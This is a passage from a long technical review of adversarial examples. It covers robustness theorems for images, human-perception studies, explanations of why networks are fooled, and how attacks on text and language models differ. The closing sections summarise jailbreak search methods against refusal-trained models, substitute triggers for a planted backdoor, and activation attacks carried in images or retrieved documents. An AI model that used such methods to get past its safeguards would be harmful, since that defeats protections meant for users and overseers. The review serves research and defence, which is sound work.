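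Part of this rise may come from the method. A box in n dimensions has no volume unless the sample contains more than n images, and each seed class has only 300, so the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. That gave them 30,000 images per class, which is ten per dimension at the smallest image size but barely more than one at the largest, and such a small sample makes the box too narrow in many directions. λ for all the seed photographs together also rose, from 0.43 to 2.31, so much of the localization is common to the whole dataset and does not separate one class from another.

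Even so, the classes are far too localized for the cube theorem. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has n = 27,648 values. If a class fits inside its box, its peak density is at least e^(λn), which for λ = 2.91 is about 10³⁴⁹⁴¹. Let γ be the mean squared change per value, so that ε² = nγ. The guaranteed unsafe share of the class becomes

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

The formula gives a positive number only if πγ is at least about as large as λ, so γ has to exceed 0.93. The square root of 0.93 is 0.96, so an attacker would have to change a typical value by 96% of the range from black to white. The attacks in the study typically needed a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁴ the formula gives a negative number with almost 35,000 digits. At 32 by 32 pixels, the sample is much less thin and λ is smaller, at 0.80, but the attacker would still have to change a typical value by half the range.

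Larger images were easier to attack, the opposite of what we would expect if localization protected trained networks. The researchers trained 192 networks, covering every combination of dataset, four network designs, four image sizes from 64 to 400 pixels across, and four treatments (no defense, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training). For each network, they found the γ that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. On the seeds, γ for an undefended network built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, fell about tenfold as image size increased, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷.

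Because γ is a squared quantity, a tenfold fall means that the typical change to a value became about three times smaller. The table gives that typical change in brightness steps of 1/255:

| Network and images | 64 pixels across | 400 pixels across |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP-based network, seeds | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Most robust network at each size, seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Most robust network at each size, dishes | 4.5 | 1.9 |
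| Most robust network at each size, generators | 2.2 | 0.45 |

The CLIP-based network resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so its own input never grows, and some of the fall may come from the resizing. The best-defended networks show the same trend.

The total ℓ2 distance, however, rose from 0.15 to 0.29 for the CLIP-based network, because the larger image has 39 times as many values to change. The distance roughly doubled, whereas the limit would have grown in proportion to the width, by a factor of 6.25, if the larger images had only contained copied pixels.

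The averaging argument for enlarged digits suggests that the images do not make this loss unavoidable. A classifier for photographs 256 pixels across could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a classifier for images 64 pixels across. An attacker would then need a γ at least as large as the one needed against the smaller classifier. Extra pixels therefore cannot reduce the robustness achievable at the smaller classifier's accuracy, although using the added detail to gain accuracy might lower robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause of the trend open.

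They also studied targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer. They extended the cube theorem to show that the extra perturbation a targeted attack needs becomes negligible as dimensions are added, provided that every label keeps at least a fixed share of the cube. This proof also needs classes of bounded density, so it guarantees nothing for their photographs. The experimental results partly matched it. For the seeds, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the γ of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. The ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6 for the dishes but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 for the generators.

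### People as proof that a robust classifier exists

If small changes cannot fool people, then a robust classifier for photographs exists, whatever the theorems imply about other kinds of data. Pal and colleagues make this argument. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) compared it to an older one in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Before any machine could recognize objects, human sight was a reason to think that one could. They also pointed out that nobody had thoroughly tested whether people resist adversarial attacks.

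The test is difficult because an attacker cannot compute the gradient of a brain. Elsayed and colleagues instead computed changes that fooled ten networks, after adding a layer that blurs an image roughly as the eye does, and hoped the changes would also fool people. The changes were visible, at up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps in the main test. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes than on clean images. They also made more mistakes than on images with the same pattern added upside down, so the loss of image quality was not the whole cause. In another test, where the image showed neither class and the changes went up to 40 steps, people chose the attacker's class more often than chance.

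The changes generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible explanations. The brain's feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that an attacker cannot find by using networks without feedback.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. People favoured the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat", choosing it 52% of the time at 2 steps, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the changes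 chose that version 85.3% of the time. When asked to name a single picture, people made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

Researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common here. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give an image, even one that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answer options.

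*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a much larger effect from changes computed with adversarially trained networks. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the changes were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were meant to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size computed with ordinary networks had almost no effect, and people also tolerate random noise of this size. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

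A budget of 30 is large for an attack on a network. The images had 150,528 values, so this budget allows a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per value. But two unrelated photographs are typically 130 apart, so the altered picture is still much closer to its original than to other photographs.

If most viewers now report a bird where there was a dog, the attack may have fooled them, or it may have turned the picture into a picture of a bird. The attack succeeds under the corrupted-instance definition, but fails under the error-region definition if what people see decides what the picture shows. Either way, no classifier that agrees with people about both pictures can withstand a change of this size. Pal and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of a change too small to turn a dog into a cat, and the budget of Gaziv and colleagues is 0.08 if an all-white image has length 1. The altered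 pictures are not natural photographs, so natural photographs of dogs and cats could still be well separated, but people's judgements support that less strongly than they seemed to.

Human vision is also less far ahead of hardened networks than the usual comparison suggests. Researchers can attack a network using its own gradient, but they can attack a person only with changes computed on a network. Gaziv and colleagues made the comparison fairer by testing one hardened network on changes computed on another. The changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted the tested network. This is evidence that a classifier can be about twice as robust as that network to attacks computed on a different network. Nobody knows how people would fare against an attack computed from the brain itself.

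## Why trained networks are fooled even where a robust classifier exists

Human sight is evidence that a classifier can resist small changes to photographs, but small changes fool networks trained in the ordinary way. If a robust classifier exists, the geometry of the images cannot be the only reason these networks fail. Researchers have proposed several other reasons, involving how networks add up evidence, which patterns they learn, how they store those patterns, and which of many possible solutions training reaches.

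### Small changes that add up

The earliest of these explanations, from Goodfellow and colleagues, needs only a linear score, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and that an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255. Changing one value moves the score by only 0.00003. But if the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, all the changes push the same way:

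150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7.

Under the usual logistic formula, a shift in the score from −2 to 2.7 raises the probability of a class from 12% to 94%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × 8/255 × √150,528, or about 0.012. The chosen change moves the score 388 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image.

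Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues fit this account. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong when the researchers shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. Training with random noise gave a larger network almost no protection. Its error rate on gradient-sign examples was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training.

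Designers keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. Many are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, with a different formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, and that gradient-sign directions tend to cross more of them than random directions do. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that many-step attacks work better than single-step attacks, although a single step would be optimal against a linear function.

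Neighbouring regions can have similar formulas, so small changes may still add up roughly as Goodfellow and colleagues described. But their account does not explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people cannot see.

### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks respond to these patterns because the patterns predict the correct class. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

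Their mathematical model has two classes with bell-curve distributions. Suppose each input consists of two values. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The first value alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and the second 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier gives the second value 400 times as much weight as the first and is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker can move the input by a distance of 0.02, this classifier's accuracy falls to 9%. A classifier that ignores the second value stays at 84%, but without an attack it is about 15 percentage points less accurate than the first classifier.

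To test whether photographs contain such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues first built a training set that mostly lacked them. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until both images produced similar activations in the last layer before the output of an adversarially trained network. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. It was fairly accurate on normal test images and kept a substantial part of that accuracy under attack. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

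In a second experiment, they did the opposite and made fragile features the only useful ones. For example, they changed a picture of a dog slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it "cat", then put it in the training set as a cat. To a person, nearly every label in this set looks wrong. They trained a new network on the set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
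|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The lowest scores, which come from training with fixed labels, are the strongest evidence. With random labels, a small part of the accuracy can come from visible features, because the alterations affect those slightly too. With fixed labels, every dog in the training set might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned what dogs look like would call every dog in the test a cat. A network trained this way can do well only by using the small alterations.

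This would also explain why attacks on one network often work on another, because two networks trained on similar photographs probably learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the designs that learned most from them were the easiest to fool with attacks computed on the original network.

Some adversarial examples do not use fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that do use fragile features. The relabelling experiment shows that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples, and that a network trained only for accuracy will use them.

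### Features that share directions

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. A layer represents features as directions in its output space, and it can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, ResNet-18, a common image network, has to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart using 512 numbers, so the directions for the classes cannot all be perpendicular.

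If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features.

Interference is the total that other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small for ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's reading, as much as if the target were present at a strength of 1.

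Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each class has its own group of input values, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. They can therefore recompute the correct class after any change to the input. Their small network compresses the input into a few numbers and then scores the classes.

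When there were as many numbers as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true one. When there were a third as many numbers as classes, attacks succeeded, and the changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0.

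Attacks transferred between networks that had arranged their features in the same way. When features occurred independently in the training data, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had a strong pattern of features occurring together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how well the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Overlap in that layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network whose layer has enough dimensions for all the classes. Stevinson and colleagues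 conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause fragility but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 numbers, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a full-size ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, which again reduced superposition according to an indirect measure. They also found that images altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as clean images did. They could not measure how much of a full-size network's fragility superposition causes, because they had no way to change the amount of superposition in the network and then attack it.

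If Gorton and Lewis are right, a network can't become more robust without storing fewer features, because features have to share directions when a network stores more of them than it has dimensions.

### The solutions that training reaches

Training starts from random weights, and small changes to the input can already fool networks with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proves this for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. In the simplest case, reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of the network's score. At least half of all rotated versions of the input then score zero or above, and at least half score zero or below. The isoperimetric inequality for rotations implies that almost every version lies close to one with the opposite answer. Because rotating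 the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights, the result holds for any given input with high probability.

If each position in the image holds d values, a change of roughly 1/√d of the input's length is enough to fool a network with random weights. A colour photograph has only three values per position, too few for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. The theorem also may not apply to trained networks, because training changes the weights.

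*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies trained two-layer networks. It uses an earlier result about gradient descent with very small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, further training makes the weights grow without limit, but their proportions converge. The limiting proportions are roughly those of a network that separates the examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. More exactly, they are those of a network that satisfies the first-order conditions for this optimum but may not be optimal.

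Small weights can make a network fragile. Suppose that there are 10,000 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each lying at a distance of 100 along its own axis. Half are labelled positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one ReLU unit per training input, both classify all of them correctly:

- In the first network, each unit has a threshold, so it responds only to inputs near its own example. An attacker has to move an example by 50 before any other unit responds, and no smaller change can reverse the answer.
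- In the second network, the weights are half as large and the units have no thresholds. Each example lies exactly where the other 9,999 units begin to respond. Moving a positive example slightly towards all 5,000 negative ones activates 5,000 units a little. A total movement of 2.83 reverses the answer.

The preference for small weights favours the second network.

Vardi and colleagues prove that if m training inputs in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular and both labels are common, training leads to a network that can be fooled on every training example by changes of order √(d/m). For the same data, they construct a network that resists changes of order √d. Adding units to the trained network does not help. A single change, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, works on every training example and on every network that such training can reach.

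The theorem applies only to training sets up to a certain size, roughly √d examples if the inputs are random. In experiments with many more examples, up to about 32,000 in 1,000 dimensions, the same kind of change still fooled the networks on at least 92% of the training examples. Networks with 100 units and with 8,000 units were about equally fragile.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs. The data form k clusters in nearly perpendicular directions, and each cluster has one label. Training produces a two-layer network that classifies new inputs accurately, but a change of order √(d/k) fools it on nearly all of them. Another two-layer network is just as accurate and resists changes of up to √d/8, so the data do not make this fragility unavoidable. If the clusters are compact, even the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies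 the label of the closest training example, is both accurate and robust.

These theorems prove that ordinary training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. They apply to two-layer networks trained on artificial data without adversarial examples, so we cannot use them to estimate how much the same tendency contributes to the fragility of deep image networks.

### Which images a network confidently assigns to a class

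Salvatore and colleagues studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look like nothing to a person. For CIFAR-10, they counted an image as confidently assigned if the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. They sampled such images with this procedure:

1. Fill an image with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust the values in the direction that raises the network's probability for the chosen class.
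3. If a value leaves the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearer limit.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They then measured how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their jth principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples all lie on a line and 3,072 if they vary equally in all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

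The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a set of samples varies in, was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy and about 10 for the photographs in a class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. Results were similar for CLIP, which matches images to text. Its samples varied in about as many directions for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

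Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network must assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not. The region assigned to that class fills so much of the space that it passes close to almost any image, including photographs of other classes.

They illustrate this with a model in which the region is an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The ellipsoid's centre and the starting image are both random points in the cube. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is approximately

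(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a mean square of 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6. The second term covers the other d directions, in which the image only has to reach the ellipsoid's edge.

In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for ellipsoids with all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.7. The model explains why the distance falls as dimension rises, but not why it is so small in real attacks.

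If the argument is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that scores networks against a standard set of strong attacks, and found that it held. The most robust networks' regions had a participation ratio of about 250, far below the ordinary network's but still about 25 times that of photographs. The squared distance from random noise to the region rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

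For most networks, the samples looked like noise. This was true even for a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, whose ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class. But for a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, some samples were recognizable as deer, dogs and horses, and the ratios for those classes were only 80, 133 and 140.

The sampling procedure may account for part of the correlation. It starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search ends near its starting point, and the samples vary in almost as many directions as the noise did. A high participation ratio is then partly a measure of fragility rather than a separate cause of it. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of the 18 networks was explicitly trained to reduce dimension. A more direct test would be to train a network that way and see whether it resists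 attacks better.

### What robustness costs

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but it needs more data, larger networks and more computation.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved a lower bound on the data needed to learn a robust classifier for Gaussian classes. According to Salvatore and colleagues, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, well beyond what ordinary learning needs. The bound is consistent with the success of defences that add generated images to the training set.

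According to Frei and colleagues, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021) proved under certain assumptions that a network with few parameters, or adjustable numbers, cannot fit its training data exactly without its output changing steeply somewhere. A robust network may therefore have to be much larger than one that merely fits the data. In early experiments with adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged their digit network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. But the results of Vardi and Frei show that size alone is not enough, because ordinary training can produce a fragile network however many units it has.

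Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn (2018) described learning problems in which training a robust classifier takes more computation than training an ordinary one. In practice, adversarial training is slow because a ten-step attack adds about ten gradient calculations each time the network trains on an image.

These efforts have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of images a network classifies correctly under attack. In 2017, the best network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. In their March 2026 study, Salvatore and colleagues list 71.07% for one of the most robust networks they tested, a 2023 design. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under attack. An ordinary ImageNet network falls from 76.52% to 0%.

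The 2023 network still fails on 29% of CIFAR-10 images, more than the estimates of Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest is unavoidable.

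## What changes when the input is text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible edit to text adds, removes or replaces a whole token. This affects the proofs and makes attacks harder to compute.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, strings of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but a single 100-word message with ten acceptable choices for each word also has 10¹⁰⁰ sensible versions. A computer that had checked a trillion strings a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁹.

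The set of possible changes is even larger for images. If an attacker can move each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 brightness steps in either direction, there are 17³⁰⁷² possible versions of the image, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. But researchers can describe this set with one number, the budget, and use a gradient to decide which way to move each value. Text lacks a comparable budget because no known distance between strings corresponds to whether they mean the same thing. This problem is separate from the size of the set. Some certificates cover huge sets of word substitutions without listing them, but someone still has to decide which substitutions to include.

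### Distance and meaning

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes the two distances that researchers most often use for text. Hamming distance is the number of tokens an attacker has to replace to turn one text into another. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, also counts insertions and deletions. The table compares three sentences with "The museum is open on Sunday", counting each word as a token and ignoring punctuation and capitals.

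| New sentence | Meaning | Hamming distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed on Sunday | reversed | 1 | 1 |
| Sunday visitors can enter the museum | same | 6 | 6 |
| Yes, the museum is open on Sunday | same | undefined, as the lengths differ | 1 |

Suppose an attacker may change only one word of a six-word sentence. That limit allows an edit that reverses the sentence's meaning but rules out a paraphrase that replaces all six words. Raising the limit to six allows the paraphrase, along with every other six-word sentence in the language.

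Embedding distance is meant to reflect meaning more closely. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and programs usually learn it from the contexts in which words occur. "Open" and "closed" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings tend to be close. If a sentence's embedding is the average of its word embeddings, replacing "open" with "closed" in a six-word sentence moves that average by a sixth of the small distance between the two words. The average also ignores word order, so the distance between "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" is zero.

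Researchers can adjust word embeddings to push antonyms apart, and can use encoders that read the whole sentence, but Roth and colleagues concluded that automatic measures of similarity were not yet close to human judgement. A current language model could probably measure similarity better, but it is also a neural network, so an attacker could search for pairs of sentences that it gets wrong.

The three definitions of an adversarial example are nearly equivalent for images, but they diverge for text because a one-word edit can easily change the right answer. A good system should therefore ignore some small edits and react to others.

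Language models from mid-2025 often kept the same answer when a change to the prompt called for a different one. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, reworded 50 programming problems and ran the models' code on the tests for the original problems. When they swapped a word that reversed the task, such as "max" for "min", 46% of the programs still solved the original problem. The code reflected the swap in at most about 54% of cases, since some of the programs that failed may simply have contained mistakes. When Ismailov and Asanova instead deleted up to 90% of the words, about 85% of the programs still passed. The name of the function to be written often revealed the original task.

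### What remains of the geometric proof

Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for ℓ0, the number of coordinates that change. This version suits text better than the others because an attacker on text replaces a few tokens completely. Under the same conditions as in the cube theorem, if an attacker may change at most ε of the n coordinates, the unsafe share of a class is at least

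1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/n),

where U is again the peak density of the class.

The proof follows the same steps as the sphere proof but uses an isoperimetric inequality for this distance. Under that inequality, the points more than ε changes away from a set fill at most exp(−ε²/n) divided by the set's volume. The points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, which gives the factor of 2.

If U = 1, the guarantee reaches 99% when ε is about 2.3√n:

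- For n = 100, an attacker needs about 23 changes, or 23% of the coordinates.
- For n = 10,000, about 230 changes are enough, or 2.3% of the coordinates.

To apply the theorem to text, we can divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as wide as the token's overall frequency. Random numbers in that range then select tokens at their usual frequencies, and n independent numbers give a string of n tokens. If a classifier sorts 10,000-token strings produced this way, and a class is spread evenly over all of them, replacing 230 tokens is enough to make the classifier mislabel 99% of the class.

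In real text, however, each word depends on the words around it. For example, "United" makes "States" far more likely than it is overall. Suppose that a class contains a document of n tokens in which the context makes each token, on average, twice as likely as its overall frequency. The document is then 2ⁿ times as likely as it would be under independent draws, so U is at least about 2ⁿ. With this value, the formula gives a positive number only if ε exceeds 0.83n, which means the attacker would have to replace more than 83% of the tokens. If the context makes each token 2.72 times as likely, ε would have to exceed n, which is impossible because the document has only n tokens.

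Context usually helps much more than this in ordinary English, so the theorem guarantees nothing for real documents, just as the cube theorem guarantees nothing for photographs. Only experiments can show how vulnerable text classifiers are.

### Words that accidentally predict the label

In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues attacked classifiers of text and DNA by replacing symbols with near-equivalents. In text, they substituted words of similar meaning and kept the altered message about as natural as the original, as measured by a language model. In DNA, several three-letter groups encode the same building block of a protein, so the researchers could change letters without changing the protein. They typically replaced 10 to 30% of the symbols and fooled the classifiers on up to 90% of inputs.

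The table shows the accuracy of two kinds of classifier before and after the attack. Naive Bayes is a linear method that adds up a weight for each word, and an LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence in order.

| Task | Classifier | Unaltered | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Naive Bayes | 97.1% | 97.7% | 15.1% |
| Spam | LSTM | 99.1% | 98.6% | 39.8% |
| Yelp reviews | Naive Bayes | 88.0% | 86.8% | 44.5% |
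| Yelp reviews | LSTM | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Mouse genes | Naive Bayes | 88.5% | – | 8.7% |
| Mouse genes | LSTM | 94.6% | – | 8.9% |

Random changes did almost no harm, as with images. People classified the altered texts about as well as the originals, which suggests that the meaning had mostly survived. The gene results don't depend on anyone's judgement of meaning. In those results, the linear classifier was, if anything, easier to fool than the networks. Changing about 5% of the letters was enough to fool it, compared with 9 to 10% for the networks.

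Kuleshov and colleagues propose accidental correlations as a cause of adversarial examples. In a finite collection of reviews, "definitely" may happen to occur more often in positive ones, even though it doesn't indicate quality. An attacker can then move a classifier that has learned this correlation towards "positive" by replacing "certainly" with "definitely".

They also estimate how many such words to expect. Suppose that V words are unrelated to the label, that each makes up a fraction p of the training text, and that the text contains D words, split evenly between two classes. By chance, the logarithm of the ratio between a word's frequencies in the two classes will exceed a threshold γ for about

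V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (4/D)(1/p − 1),

of these words, where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. For example, let there be 5,000 unrelated words, each making up one word in 10,000 of a million-word training set. Each occurs about 50 times in each class. About 107 of them will nevertheless be at least 1.5 times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones.

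With ten times as much text, the expected number is practically zero. Accidental correlations should therefore matter less for systems trained on enormous collections, except for rare words. But more data does not remove real correlations that have little to do with meaning. For instance, spam might mention dogs more often than other mail. Such words resemble the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

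This explanation is best supported for Naive Bayes, whose weights are these frequency ratios. For neural networks, the calculation assumes that training picks up the same correlations. The networks' weakness also seems to come partly from how they process embeddings. Training the gene LSTM on small adversarial changes to its embeddings raised its accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9%.

### Why gradients help less with tokens

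A language model first converts each token into an embedding of several hundred or several thousand numbers. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate a gradient for these numbers, just as for pixels. But only the embeddings of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary correspond to anything a user can type, and a step along the gradient almost never lands on one of them.

The attacker can round the altered embedding to the nearest token, but this often fails. If the step is small, the nearest token is usually still the original one. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports changes that substantially altered the embeddings but left the recovered tokens unchanged. If the attacker first optimizes the embedding freely and then rounds it, the rounding often moves it far enough to break the attack, according to *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock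 Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025). Practical methods therefore use the gradient as a rough guide to which replacements to test, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls these methods brittle because they have to convert back to tokens.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often these methods miss attacks that exist. They used brute force on GPT-2, a small early language model, to find short strings that made it produce a particular rare continuation, so every test case had a known solution. They then ran two published search methods on the same cases. The better one solved 11.1% and the other 3.1%. Even when allowed ten times as many tokens as the known solution, the methods solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. A failed search of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a language model is robust.

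Attackers do not have to find a particular string, because many strings can have the same effect. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied a model with hidden triggers, strings its trainers taught it to answer in a set way. A search with full access to the weights found substitute strings that produced the planted behaviour about 99% of the time, but it recovered only about 17% of the true triggers, against a baseline of 14%. Blocking one string therefore does not stop the others from working.

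Search methods have also improved. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better methods would succeed against text-only models trained to refuse harmful requests. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) later compared five attacks on ten models with downloadable weights. A random search that also used a prompt template succeeded on 89% of requests on average, compared with 28% for a well-known gradient-guided search. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent designed search methods that outperformed the published ones.

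### Attacks that bypass the tokens

Some systems let attackers avoid the limits of the vocabulary. Many models that accept images convert them into embeddings and place these among the text embeddings. Some systems that look up documents insert them in a similar form. An attacker who controls the image or document can then make small, continuous changes to the model's activations, the numbers it calculates from its input.

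*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares changing a language model's input tokens with changing its activations. In both cases, the attacker tries to make a model with 70 million parameters produce an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. Different outputs need different inputs, so an attacker who wants to be able to force any sequence of t tokens must control at least t input tokens. In practice, the attacker had to replace about eight input tokens for each output token, but could force about 24 output tokens by changing the activations of a single input token.

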